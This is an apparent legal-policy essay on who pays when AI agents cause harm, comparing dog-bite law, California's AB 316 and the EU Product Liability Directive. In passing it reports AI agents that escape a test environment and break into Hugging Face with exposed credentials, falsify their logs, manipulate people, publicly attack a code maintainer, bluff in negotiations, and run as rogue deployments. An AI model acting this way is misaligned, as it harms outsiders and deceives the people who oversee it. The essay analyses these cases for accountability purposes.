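Each version of a model is best treated as one dog that can be in thousands of places at once. A bite by one spaniel is little evidence about its littermates, but all copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. If one copy breaks into a company, every other copy with similar tools and instructions has the same tendency to do so, though chance and circumstances mean that not all of them will act on it. A dog can be dangerous even if it bites on only one walk in five. Likewise, Mythos 5 was not necessarily safe just because it kept to its task in most runs of the Institute's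 original test.

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes a problem with punishing AI agents. If the law punishes a single copy, the user can open a new chat and start again, but if it punishes the model, it also punishes copies that did nothing wrong. Krook also mentions a proposal by Arbel, Salib and Goldstein to group a user's agents into an "algorithmic corporation" that could pay fines. A knowledge rule doesn't require punishing agents or grouping them, because a person or company pays, and a court only has to ask what they had learned about the model.

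### Who learns of the danger

The developer of an AI agent usually learns that it is dangerous before the agent's users do. Suppose an agent cancels a stranger's booking in one errand out of a thousand. A florist who sends it on 250 errands a year has a 22% chance of seeing this happen at least once that year. A developer whose customers send it on a million errands will have about a thousand incidents, and needs to hear of only a few to know of the danger. Under the scienter rule, the developer would then be strictly liable for the next cancelled booking, while a florist who had heard nothing would not be. This is sensible because only the developer can correct the model. For the rule to be fair, a developer that learns of the danger should have to tell its customers.

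An update makes the developer's knowledge less certain. The new version may have lost the dangerous tendency or acquired a new one. A court could presume that a known tendency survives an update until the developer shows otherwise. That would put the burden of proof on the company that made the change and can test its effect. If the tendency is new, the developer's knowledge of the old version would prove little, and the victim would have to rely on negligence.

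### Earlier incidents and published warnings

California alleges incidents involving a code library and a wiki, but it is arguable whether these gave OpenAI knowledge of a tendency to break into companies. If the tendency was only to create spam, the July attack on Hugging Face did not result from it, and section 23 would not apply. But if the agents had left their test environment and used outsiders' systems without permission, as the state also alleges, the attack was a worse case of the same behavior.

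*Flanders* favours the second description. The Goodfellows' dog had never bitten a person, and a court that demanded an exact match would have dismissed Flanders's claim. New York's test is whether earlier behaviour put others at risk of harm, and escaping agents do that even if they have so far caused only disruption. OpenAI could reply that it missed the signs. If its staff had received alerts, it would be in much the same position as owners who are at home while their dog throws itself at the window. If the only evidence was in transcripts that nobody had opened, OpenAI would have a better defence under a "reason to know" standard than under New York's "should have known" standard.

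Outsiders can also give a company notice. By the end of June, METR, the nonprofit whose staff later helped to investigate the July attack, had published its first Frontier Risk Report, which studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its conclusion that agents inside AI companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

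OpenAI was one of the four companies that gave METR access, so it would struggle to claim that it had never heard of the risk. But the report is fairly weak proof of a particular propensity. It covers four companies' models together, its claim is qualified by "plausibly", and a group of agents running in secret is different from a break-in at another company. The report would be more useful in a negligence claim, as evidence that a careful company would have checked its test environment before July.

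Companies' own documents can be more specific. A system card describes how a new model behaved in tests and what risks its developer sees. A sentence reporting that the model had attacked outsiders in tests would show that the company knew of that tendency, whereas a general risk rating, like the one Anthropic raised in its card for Mythos 5.1, would not show knowledge of any particular tendency. A claimant could also use outside reviews of such documents to show what the reviewers had told the company, and when. METR (2026), for example, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI automating research, then updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make, and listed the differences between the two versions of the review.

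The florist is unlikely to read any of this. A warning deep in a technical document does not give her reason to know of the danger, although it might be enough for a bank with its own AI team.

### An Animals Act for AI agents

Krook, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, proposes adapting the Animals Act for AI. His article is mainly about agents that commit crimes by hiring people for odd jobs, and he worries that nobody would be liable in many such cases. He compares releasing an agent to letting a wild animal loose. The user would be its keeper and strictly liable if he knew the agent was dangerous, for example because it lacked safeguards or had a known criminal tendency.

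Krook doubts that this would cover an agent's first offence. If the agent has never behaved dangerously, the user does not know it is dangerous and so is not liable. If its misbehaviour is "random and sporadic", the user may never gain that knowledge.

The doubt comes partly from Krook's reading of the Act. He treats knowledge as a condition of liability for dangerous species, but English law requires it only for other species. If Parliament listed certain agents as dangerous, such as those that can break into computers and run without the usual filters, their keepers would be liable even for a first attack. For ordinary agents, *Mirvahedy* would fill some of the gap, because a keeper who knows how such agents behave under pressure would meet the knowledge requirement even if he had never seen his own behave that way. The gap would remain for behaviour that nobody had seen before, as Anthropic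 says was true of Mythos 5's manipulation of real people in the British test.

The user is also an odd choice of keeper. Under the Act, a keeper is normally someone who owns or possesses the animal. The florist does neither, since her agent runs on the developer's computers and the developer can change it or switch it off. Krook also suggests strict liability for developers when their agents endanger society as a whole. But the cancelled booking is too small for that, and under his scheme the fishmonger might have no claim against anyone.

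### The reward for not looking

Halligan's complaint about *Bard* applies to any rule that makes people liable only for dangers they know about. Suppose a new agent has a 10% chance of containing a hidden fault that would cause $5 million of harm. A test that is certain to reveal the fault costs $50,000, and repairing it would cost another $100,000. Testing and any repair cost $60,000 on average and prevent an expected loss of $500,000. But a developer that is liable only for known faults saves the $60,000 by not testing, and other people bear the loss. A test that revealed the fault would also create evidence that the developer knew about it.

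Negligence law offers one answer, a duty to test. Under the formula B < P × L, a developer is careless if it skips a $60,000 precaution (B) against an expected loss of $500,000 (P × L), and its ignorance is part of that carelessness. The developer has to foresee only that an untested agent may have a serious fault, not which one. The difficulty of foreseeing an agent's actions is therefore less of an obstacle to applying negligence law than Krook thinks. Proof is a harder problem, because the victim must show what a proper test would have found, and the developer holds the model. If the developer refuses to let the victim's expert test the model, a court should assume that the test would have found the fault.

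The other answer is strict liability without a knowledge test, as in California's dog-bite statute. The developer then expects to pay $500,000 if it does nothing and $60,000 if it tests, so it has no reason to stay ignorant, and the victim does not have to prove what a test would have shown. But the developer also pays for faults that no reasonable test could have found, which may discourage useful products. Dog-bite statutes work partly because a bite is easy to recognise. A statute on "harm by AI agents" would lead to disputes over what counted, so legislators would need an equally clear trigger, such as entering a computer system without the owner's permission.

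A duty to test is the better choice for most agents. It makes developers liable if they avoid finding out whether their agents are dangerous, without making them pay for every accident. Strict liability suits agents that can break into other people's systems, because the harm is severe and easy to identify, and the victims cannot protect themselves by choosing a safer product.

Legislators who impose strict liability may want to exempt safety tests, since society benefits when developers look for dangerous behaviour before release. Washington's police dog exemption is a poor model for this, because a phrase like its "lawful application" could protect OpenAI for the whole of its July test. Under the reasoning in *Finch*, an agent that leaves its task during an authorised test is still on duty. California's exemption is a better model because it would leave OpenAI liable to Hugging Face, which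 had no part in the test.

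## California's AB 316 and the EU product liability directive

An AI agent has a manufacturer, unlike a dog, which may have a breeder, a trainer, an owner and a handler. Two recent laws affect the developer's liability to strangers. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed or used an AI system from defending themselves by blaming the system itself. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, goes much further by making software developers strictly liable for some kinds of harm.

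### Breeders, kennels and trainers

Breeders, trainers and kennels can be liable for a dog as well as its owner, mostly for carelessness. In California everyone must use ordinary care in managing their property and themselves. A breeder would have a poor defence if he sold a family a dog without telling them he knew it had bitten children. So would a trainer who carelessly taught a dog to chase joggers. A kennel controls the dogs it boards, and in many states it counts as their keeper while they stay.

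Product liability would be stricter, but American courts disagree about whether it covers animals. In 1985 an Oregon court applied it to a pet shop that had sold a rabid skunk. In 1980 an Illinois court refused to apply it to diseased pigs, reasoning that strict liability does not suit something whose character can easily change after it leaves the seller. That reasoning fits a puppy even better than a pig, because a puppy's temper depends on how somebody other than the seller treats it for years.

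The Illinois court's reasoning counts against AI developers. Usually only the developer can change the model, and if the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer never hands it over. A breeder, by contrast, can't retrain a puppy he has sold unless its owner lets him.

### The defence that AB 316 removes

AB 316 added section 1714.46 to California's Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not assert that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". This covers OpenAI as the developer of a model, another company that adapts the model for florists, and a florist who uses it. The definition of AI is broad enough to include a spam filter. Unlike California's dog-bite statute, the section has no exemption for the police.

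Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, was thinking partly of chatbots that had coaxed children into self-harm. Her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) quotes her calling the law "a simple but powerful guardrail".

AB 316 is simple, but it may not change much, because defendants were not winning with the argument it bars, that the AI acted autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis written for the senators considering the bill, found no defendant who had succeeded with this argument, but it describes one who tried. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt, who was flying to his grandmother's funeral, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A tribunal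 in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02, without needing a special statute.

The law's supporters mainly wanted to settle the point before companies spent years litigating it. That was a reasonable aim, because other companies could have made a stronger version of the argument than Air Canada, whose chatbot only gave wrong information on the company's own website. A company whose agent had broken into a stranger's server against its instructions could have argued that the agent's choice broke the chain of causation.

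### What a defendant can still argue

TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They feared that courts would read it as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even if it was relevant to causation, foreseeability or someone else's fault. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), senators amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remain available. The final text expressly allows evidence on all three subjects.

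AB 316 therefore does not create strict liability. The plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, acknowledged that it does not make a plaintiff's case easier to prove and wished it had gone further. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

A jury may see little difference between the forbidden argument and the permitted ones. The florist may not argue that she owes nothing because the agent cancelled the fishmonger's booking by its own choice, but she may argue that no careful florist would have expected a booking assistant to do that. Both arguments rely on the agent's independence. A court should ask whether the defendant is using that independence to show that her own conduct was careful or to shift the blame to the software. Otherwise, defendants could use foreseeability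 to revive the banned defence.

A police dog handler's plea that the dog acted on its own is different because it denies something the claimant has to prove. An excessive force claim fails without an intentional seizure, and a spontaneous bite is not one. AB 316 leaves such state-of-mind requirements in place, including the requirement in California's computer crime law that a person act "knowingly". In negligence cases, the plea is weak even without AB 316, because a dog's tendency to act on its own is the reason for keeping it on a leash.

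The suits against OpenAI could test how far the section reaches, because it applies when AI has allegedly harmed "the plaintiff". Hugging Face would clearly meet that condition. The nonprofit that sued in September might not, since it did not own the servers, and OpenAI could argue that the section does not cover the nonprofit's case. Even if the section does not apply, judges may well reject the autonomy argument in that case for the reasons the Canadian tribunal gave.

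### Software as a product in the EU

Lawyers argued for years about whether the EU's first product liability directive, from 1985, covered software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces it and settles the question by defining software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. The software's developer is its manufacturer. The directive exempts free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a paid agent is liable for its defects.

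The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. A court considers the expectations of the public at large, so showing that every major lab has trouble containing its agents would not help OpenAI much. A developer also can't make a dangerous agent safe by listing everything that might go wrong.

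According to the directive's introductory text, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. This supports making the developer pay, whereas AB 316 only stops the developer from blaming the software. But the introductory text only helps to interpret the directive's rules. A claimant still needs to show a defect, and an agent that does something odd is not necessarily unsafe.

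Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. For software, this defence fails while the manufacturer controls the product, which it does as long as it can supply updates. A developer is therefore liable for a bad update and for failing to supply one that the product needs to stay safe. The Illinois court refused to hold a seller liable for changes beyond its control, and the EU applies the same principle to a seller that stays in control.

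AI developers have a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the developer itself knew. A developer that skipped a standard safety test could not escape liability by saying it didn't know what the test would have found. This avoids the main weakness of the scienter rule, which gives owners a reason not to find out whether their dogs are dangerous. Governments may also remove the defence for particular kinds of product if they can justify it.

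### Evidence and presumptions

A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The developer may have to compile documents for the purpose and present them in a form people can understand. The judge can restrict access to trade secrets. If the developer fails to disclose the required evidence, the court presumes the product was defective.

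This change matters more in Europe because American claimants already have broad rights to demand documents from the other side. It may not give claimants everything they need, because the duty covers only evidence that the developer already has or can compile, and replaying the agent's task with a precaution added creates new evidence. Courts will have to decide whether the duty extends to giving the claimant's expert access to the model.

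The court also presumes a defect if the product did not comply with a safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes. In technically complex cases, a claimant who would face excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link need only show that it is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works to establish that difficulty. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

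### The losses it leaves out

Under the directive, only human beings can recover damages. They can recover for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property unless they use it exclusively for work, and for destroyed or corrupted data that they do not use for work. The directive does not cover purely financial loss or breaches of privacy, though victims may have a claim for those under other laws.

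These limits exclude both the fishmonger, whose fish were stock for his business, and Hugging Face, which is a company.

According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French news report, JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give their login details to an AI agent will bear any resulting losses. The directive would not help these customers recover the money from the agent's developer either.

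The EU directive would also not cover much of developers' private testing. A manufacturer is not liable if it neither placed the product on the EU market nor put it into service there. An unreleased model that escapes from a laboratory in San Francisco would therefore not be covered, however much damage it does to people in Europe. This is a serious gap, because the incidents in July happened during tests.

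### Which countries are ready

The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products remain under the 1985 rules. An agent that went on sale in November 2026 could still come under the new rules after a major update, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as new.

Member states are adopting the directive at different speeds. Hungary passed its law in December 2025, and Lithuania and Croatia followed in the summer, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Germany's parliament approved its version in October, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), and it takes effect on 9 December. In Sweden, a parliamentary committee backed a law that would start on 1 January 2027, about three weeks late, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*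 (2026).

Austria is further behind. Its government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung*, by the Austrian consultant Januschewsky (2026). In September, the Drug and Device Law Blog (2026) listed France and Ireland among the states that had not yet published a draft.

A directive generally binds governments, not private companies, so a victim in a country that misses the deadline usually cannot sue a developer under the directive itself. She can ask the court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, or she can try to recover her loss from the state, which is a slow process for a small loss such as deleted photographs.

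### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for cases that product liability misses. It would have helped people and companies bring fault-based claims against businesses that develop or use AI. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

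The incidents of 2026 have revived the argument. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament debated in October whether to bring the proposal back. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a new law to cover the development and testing of AI, which would close the gap for unreleased models. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, an Italian socialist, also discussed the case for new rules with Jahangir (2026).

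Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in its AI Act, parts of which have not yet taken effect. Her worry about adding more regulation is fair, especially for small companies. But the AI Act mainly requires companies to build and use AI safely, and regulators enforce it with fines, which do not compensate a person whose files an agent deleted. That person may get compensation under national negligence law, but would have to prove fault without the directive's presumptions, under rules that vary by country.

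### An agent that deletes a stranger's files

Suppose a wedding venue keeps photographs on a shared online drive. A florist who supplies the venue buys an AI agent and asks it to make room on the drive for pictures of her bouquets. The agent deletes two folders that belong to strangers and have no backup. One holds a guest's family videos, and the other holds a photographer's paid work. A recovery firm charges the guest and the photographer 800 dollars or euros each, and the photographer also has to refund the couple 3,000 because their pictures arrive late.

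In California, both strangers could sue the florist in negligence. They would have to show that a careful person would have limited what the agent could delete, or checked its list first, and that doing so would have saved the files. AB 316 stops her from defending herself by saying that the agent chose the folders. She could still argue that nothing had suggested the agent would touch other people's files, or that the developer was more to blame.

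The strangers could also sue the developer for careless design or testing, particularly if other customers had already complained about deleted files. A strict product liability claim is less certain, because American courts have not settled whether software is a product.

In both claims, the developer and the florist could argue that a deleted file is not damaged property. In 2003 a California appeal court held that a company's lost database was not a "direct physical loss" under its insurance policy. That ruling was about the wording of a contract, so it does not decide what counts as damage in tort, but the argument there would be similar. If a court treated the loss as purely financial, the strangers would probably lose a negligence claim.

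Under the EU directive, the guest could claim from the developer without proving carelessness. She would argue that an agent which deletes a stranger's videos while tidying a drive has obviously malfunctioned. The developer might reply that the florist had asked for deletions and given the agent access to every folder. The agent's logs should show what the florist asked for, and the court could order the developer to disclose them. If the developer is outside the EU, the guest could also sue the agent's importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU.

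The florist is not liable under the directive, because she only used the agent. She would count as its manufacturer if she sold it under her own brand. She might also count as one if she substantially modified it without the developer's consent and then used it. Otherwise, anyone suing her has to rely on national law.

| Loss | Negligence claim in California | Claim under the EU directive |
|---|---|---|
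| Recovering the guest's videos | Yes, if deleted files count as damaged property | Yes, from the developer |
| The guest's distress | Usually not | Only if national law allows it |
| Recovering the photographer's files | Yes, if deleted files count as damaged property | No |
| The photographer's refund | Possibly, if deleted files count as damaged property | No |

The guest's claim in the EU is weaker than the table suggests. If she had a free backup, there would be no material loss to compensate. If she is a teacher and kept lesson plans in the same folder, the developer could argue that she used the data for work. The directive excludes data used for work, even if the owner also uses it privately, but it would cover a laptop that she used for both teaching and family videos. Legislators drew this distinction to limit lawsuits over data, but it will seem arbitrary to people who keep work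 and personal files together.

### Dividing the loss between developer and operator

The victim mainly wants somebody to pay, but the developer and the operator also care about how they share the cost. Suppose a California jury finds the developer 70% at fault for the guest's $800 loss and the florist 30%. Each is liable to the guest for the full amount of her economic losses, so she can collect from whichever has the money. If the developer pays it all, it can recover $240 from the florist. The jury cannot assign a share to the agent, because AB 316 allows evidence only about the fault of another "person or entity", and an AI agent is not a legal person.

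The split should depend on what the developer and the florist each controlled. The developer decides how the model behaves when a drive is full, whether it asks before deleting anything, and how quickly an update corrects a known fault. The florist chooses the task and the folders the agent may open, and she can check its work. If the agent ignored a clear setting that protected other people's folders, the developer should bear nearly all of the loss. If the florist had switched that setting off after a warning, she should bear most of it. When one company fills both roles, as OpenAI did in July, the loss doesn't need to be split.

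Replays can help a court decide whether each precaution would have worked, but they cannot determine each party's percentage of fault. A replay might show that the files would have survived if the florist had restricted the agent's access, and also if the developer had made the agent ask first. In that case, each failure was a cause of the whole loss. The jury has to compare how blameworthy the florist and the developer were, and the effort each precaution required is a sensible guide. The developer could add a confirmation step once for all its customers, while thousands of florists would each have to find the right setting.

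Under the EU directive, the guest's claim is first against the developer. The florist's carelessness does not reduce the developer's liability to the guest, although the guest's own carelessness would. The developer can try to recover part of what it pays from the florist under national law.

This protects victims well, but it may not protect the florist. The directive bars a developer from using contract terms to limit what it owes an injured person, but it does not generally prevent the developer from requiring business customers to reimburse it afterwards. Unless national law treats such a term as unfair, the developer could pay the guest 800 euros and then recover the money from the florist.

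## The Harvard canine framework and its rivals

Under AB 316 and the EU directive, a victim needs to find a developer or an operator to sue. Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, doubts that this will always be possible, and he sorts AI agents partly by whether someone is responsible for them. The Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* presented the scheme in July 2026. Weinstock first compared AI with dogs eight years earlier, in a reading group on self-driving cars, and later developed the idea with Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, and Josh Joseph, chief AI scientist at the university's Berkman Klein Center.

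Other scholars reject the comparison or do without it, and their proposals would often make a different person pay.

### Four kinds of canine

Weinstock's Canine Agentic Framework has two measures. Domesticity means an agent's tie to a responsible person, or how much anyone can control it. Dangerousness means how much harm it could do, which rises sharply if it can spend money. Together they give four classes:

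| Class | Domesticated | Dangerous | Weinstock's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Yes | No | Air Canada's chatbot, which offered a discount the airline did not want to honour |
| Pit bull | Yes | Yes | Military AI |
| Fox | No | No | An agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| Wolf | No | Yes | An agent that empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet |

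The classes are easy to remember, and both measures are worth considering when deploying a new agent. The examples are less reliable. Military AI, for instance, has an obvious owner, but the US government is generally immune from claims over combat, so a victim who knows whose system caused the harm may still have nobody to sue.

Weinstock's fox seems to be based on an incident in February 2026, which Yao (2026) describes in more detail in *Acting with AI*. An agent offered code to a software project, the maintainer rejected it, and the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer. Its operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, submit fixes, respond to other programmers and blog, and had not read the post before it went out. The operator later came forward. If this is the incident Weinstock means, the agent was more like a dog whose owner had not yet been identified than a fox.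 The maintainer only needed to find out who the operator was, but the victim of a truly ownerless agent would need another source of compensation.

### Escaped pit bulls

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were certainly dangerous, but they do not fit neatly into any class. They count as pit bulls if domesticity means having a responsible party, because OpenAI had trained them and set them to work, and California easily named a defendant. But if domesticity means being under control, they were wolves for several days, because OpenAI did not know what the agents were doing.

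Weinstock treats control and identifiable ownership as one measure, perhaps because a leash both controls a dog and shows whose it is. But an AI agent can have a known owner who has lost control of it. Under animal law, a tiger's owner remains responsible when it escapes. The July agents are best described as escaped pit bulls, and OpenAI cannot use their escape as a defence.

The classes also suit deployments better than models. If the florist deletes her card details from her agent's account, the agent immediately becomes less dangerous, but an owner can't change a dog's breed. The agents in July also didn't all behave alike. Wijk and colleagues describe one that decided not to take part after concluding that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face.

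### Agents that nobody owns

Weinstock expects true wolves to appear. Agents can give work to other agents, and there may one day be thousands of layers of them, none with any tie to a person. Other agents will be strays, still running after someone gave them a task and forgot about them.

Long chains of hand-offs between agents could defeat an investigator. If each hand-off has a 99% chance of leaving a usable record, a complete trail survives 100 hand-offs 37% of the time, but 1,000 only about once in 23,000. However, a victim may not need the complete trail, because an AI agent runs on computers that somebody owns and somebody usually pays for. Weinstock acknowledges that computing power is the main limit on how many agents there can be. The customer who pays is a good person to start with, and the company that rents out the computers can at least switch the agent off once it knows. An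 agent that paid its own bills with stolen cryptocurrency would come closest to a wolf, which finds its own food.

Under England's Animals Act, a person who loses or abandons an animal remains its keeper until somebody else becomes one. A similar rule for AI would give people a reason to shut down agents they have finished with.

Weinstock's main practical suggestion is a digital collar that identifies an agent's owner. A bank's website could refuse entry to agents without one, and a shop could let agents browse but not buy. Some of the technology exists. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Internet Was Built for Human Agency*, the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools and data, is developing an authorisation system based on OAuth. OAuth lets people give one service limited access to another without handing over a password. But a collar wouldn't identify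 an agent that used someone else's credentials, as OpenAI's agents did when they got into Hugging Face with valid credentials that someone had left exposed online.

Weinstock has also been studying England's 1217 Charter of the Forest, which required dogs kept in the royal forests to have three claws cut from a forefoot so that they could not chase the king's deer. Inspectors checked every third year, and the owner of an unclipped dog paid three shillings. The rule applied whether or not a dog had ever chased a deer. A spending cap that an agent cannot lift would work in much the same way.

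Weinstock's most controversial idea is that the law may need to let AI agents sue and be sued. Weinstock also calls this incorporation, because the word "personhood" makes people nervous. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) explain in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that human beings are legal persons because of what they are, while a company is one because the law created it to organise liability among people. Incorporation would treat AI agents like companies, without implying that they have dignity or a right to life.

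*The Phantom Agent*, by Gervais and Nay, notes that several US states already let an AI system run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. But Gervais and Nay oppose making the AI itself a legal person, because no court can meaningfully fine it and it can turn into "different" persons. A victim who wins a case against an incorporated agent with no money collects nothing, so incorporation would help victims only if the agent had to carry insurance or leave a deposit.

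It is also unclear why a wolf would register. Weinstock hopes that access to banks and shops will lead agents to accept the rules, much as food from villagers led wolves to tame themselves in the traditional story. That might work for a stray that needs to pay for its servers, but an agent that can already steal has less to gain from registering.

When the owner of property is missing, courts have long been able to hear a case against the property itself, as in *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828). This let the court decide who should have the casks but, as Alexander and colleagues stress, did not make the casks responsible for anything. If a court could seize an ownerless agent's cryptocurrency wallet, it could treat the wallet the same way and pay the victim from it. Where there is nothing to seize, only a compensation fund would help. D'Souza's *New Report Explores Liability for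 Agentic AI* describes such no-fault schemes as one of three options that Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group, examined. Britain has long had a fund, paid for by motor insurers, for people injured by drivers who were never found.

### The operator as employer

In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Lior (2020) rejects the comparison with animals for two reasons. First, people cannot reliably sort AI into wild and domesticated, since engineers have trained all of it and none is fully predictable. Second, animals have purposes of their own, whereas people create AI only to serve human purposes.

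The Hugging Face agents show that the sorting problem is real. But Lior also argues that the choice between wild and domesticated hardly matters, because both lead to strict liability. That is wrong when the owner had no reason to think the animal dangerous, as in the case of the man whose friend's ram broke five of his ribs. The point about purpose is weaker for police dogs than for most animals, because people breed and train them for a job.

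Lior would instead treat the AI as an employee, so that whoever stands in the employer's place, known as the principal, pays for the harm even if they weren't careless. A court would identify the principal by asking who was best able to supervise and direct the AI in the circumstances. In Lior's example, a security robot runs over an infant at a shopping centre. If the centre owned the robot and chose its route, the centre is the principal. If the designer knew of the fault and had not updated the software, the designer is a principal too, and the victim can recover the full amount from either.

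The best argument for Lior's rule is that it gives operators a reason to limit how much they use AI, which negligence law mostly doesn't. An operator who runs 10,000 agents with reasonable care will cause more accidents than one who runs ten with the same care, but neither is liable for negligence. Lior's rule would make both pay for the accidents they cause, so the larger operator would have to consider whether the last few thousand agents are worth running.

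Employers are not liable for harm an employee causes while on a frolic, meaning a substantial departure from the job for the employee's own purposes. A van driver who crashes while visiting a friend two towns away is on a frolic. Lior thinks an AI agent can never be on one, because it has no private life. Its typical fault is "excessive loyalty", pursuing the assigned task by extreme means, which describes the July attack well.

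Lior admits that the comparison with employees is also imperfect. An employee who injures someone is personally liable, and the employer is also liable for the employee's wrong. An AI agent cannot be liable, so any liability is the operator's own. This can affect insurance coverage, because a policy may cover liability for someone else's wrongs but exclude liability for the policyholder's own.

### Was it the job or a frolic?

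Yao disagrees with Lior about frolics. Yao would have courts read the log of what the user asked for and what the agent did, then classify the harmful step:

- If the user controlled every step, the AI was a tool, and ordinary product law applies.
- If the AI gave advice and a person acted on it, as when lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, liability depends on how clearly the AI showed its uncertainty and how carefully the person checked.
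- If the user set a goal and the agent chose harmful means, the agent resembles an independent contractor, whose client usually does not pay for the contractor's methods. The developer may be liable for failing to limit those means.
- If no chain of steps connects the harm to the user's goal, the agent was on a "computational frolic". The user pays nothing and the developer is strictly liable.

The case of Sebastian Heyneman shows why the log matters. He asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, while he slept. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The sponsorship was a way to get him to Davos, so Yao does not consider it a frolic. But Heyneman had not approved it, and Yao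 would ask why the agent could commit him to that much without checking first.

The florist's agent also chose a bad way to reach a goal she had set. Yao would probably put most of the blame on the developer, for letting the agent cancel a stranger's booking without asking the florist. Under Lior's rule, the fishmonger could collect from the florist if she was a principal.

Yao is more persuasive about which of them should ultimately bear the loss, because the developer can add a confirmation step for everyone. But a victim should not need the log to know whom to sue. The developer often holds the log, and an agent may have falsified it, as some of OpenAI's agents did. Yao would let courts presume the worst if a company's records are missing or unreliable. It would be simpler to let the fishmonger collect from either party, then use the log to divide the cost between them.

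The disagreement changes little for OpenAI, which would have to pay as the developer even if a court called the July attack a frolic.

### Intentions without a mind

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, want to close the gap in hacking laws when neither a program nor its company has the required intention. They propose that the law presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. It would hold the people and companies behind the programs to objective standards, usually reasonable care.

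Ayres and Balkin base their argument on why liability sometimes depends on what a defendant was thinking. In the United States, a politician suing over a false statement must prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility, because people might otherwise be too afraid to criticise politicians. A program does not fear lawsuits and has no liberty to protect, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to give it the same allowance.

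They would make people liable in three ways: for what an AI agent does on their behalf, for careless design, training or supervision, and for carelessly hosting a program for others to use. Under the third, the victim of an ownerless agent might be able to sue the hosting company if it should have known the agent was dangerous.

Treating AI systems as risky agents without intentions is closer to dog law than it looks. The law also treats dogs this way and holds people responsible for the harm dogs cause. The main difference is that a duty of reasonable care, unlike the scienter rule, does not reward an owner for staying ignorant of the danger.

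Gervais and Nay go further and argue that courts should sometimes treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional. The law already does this for companies, which have no minds but can commit crimes that require intent. A court would consider how independently the AI acted, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting was. Responsibility would always fall on people or companies.

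Two experiments were designed to show that agents behave as though they had intentions. In 50 trials, an agent had to build a small web server with a login system while files, permissions and settings broke. It changed methods, and sometimes gave up, but never changed its goal. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents bluffed by inventing budget limits. The first result is weak evidence, since a good tracking dog also persists. The bluffing matters more, because it suggests that a company sending an agent to negotiate should expect it to mislead people.

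Gervais and Nay argue that AI differs from animals because engineers design AI systems, so the systems' conduct can be traced to human choices. Elsewhere in the article, they compare training to growing something and say that designers cannot fully explain the result. Both descriptions are fair, but together they make the contrast with a trained dog smaller than Gervais and Nay suggest.

### Where the comparison with dogs breaks down

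A stronger objection is that AI agents can understand rules. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that an animal's actions cannot violate the law, whereas AI systems can already read laws and reason about them. They propose placing legal duties on agents themselves and requiring developers to design agents that obey the law, especially in government, where officials' immunity weakens the threat of a lawsuit.

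Operators can give an agent a written prohibition with almost no effort, a precaution that dog owners lack. A prohibition does not guarantee obedience, however. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so even though they had recognised that they were out of bounds, which should worry a developer more than a misunderstanding would.

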